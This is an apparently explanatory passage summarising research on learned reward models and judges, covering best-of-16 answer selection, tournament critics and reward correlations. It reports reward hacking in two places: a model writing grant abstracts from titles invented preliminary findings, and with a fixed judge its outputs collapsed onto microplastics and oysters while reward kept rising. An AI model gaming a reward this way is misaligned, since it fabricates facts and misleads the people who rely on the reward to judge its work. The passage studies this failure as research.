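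Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles, using a judge with 235 billion parameters. Evaluators who held or were studying for biomedical doctorates saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly 55 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The error rate was 44 per cent for abstracts the model wrote before training, and at most 37 per cent for those from three leading commercial models. Five language models serving as evaluators chose wrongly 35 per cent of the time.

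These tests measure resemblance to the demonstrations. Later in training, the abstracts began to cite preliminary findings, as real ones do. The model was given only a title, so it must have invented them. Real applicants report findings to support their proposals, but this reward encourages anything that makes the text look real.

### Using the reward after training

Fanconi and colleagues used their learned reward to choose among 16 answers to each question, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. The reward also located the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy. Cai and colleagues used their critic to judge knockout tournaments between answers. With 16 answers per question, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder mathematics problems from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. Bou and colleagues use their judge only during training,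 so users of the finished model can discard it.

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the rewards from their online version and standard quality scores. It was 0.64 for one summarisation task and 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for mathematics, where the score depends on the final number alone. They propose using such rewards in later training on human preferences.

Training a new model on a saved reward is riskier than ranking finished answers. Cai and colleagues found that their critic could prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and they could not extract a stable set of criteria from it. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts, with a fixed commercial language model as the judge, and told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were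 about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed diverse.
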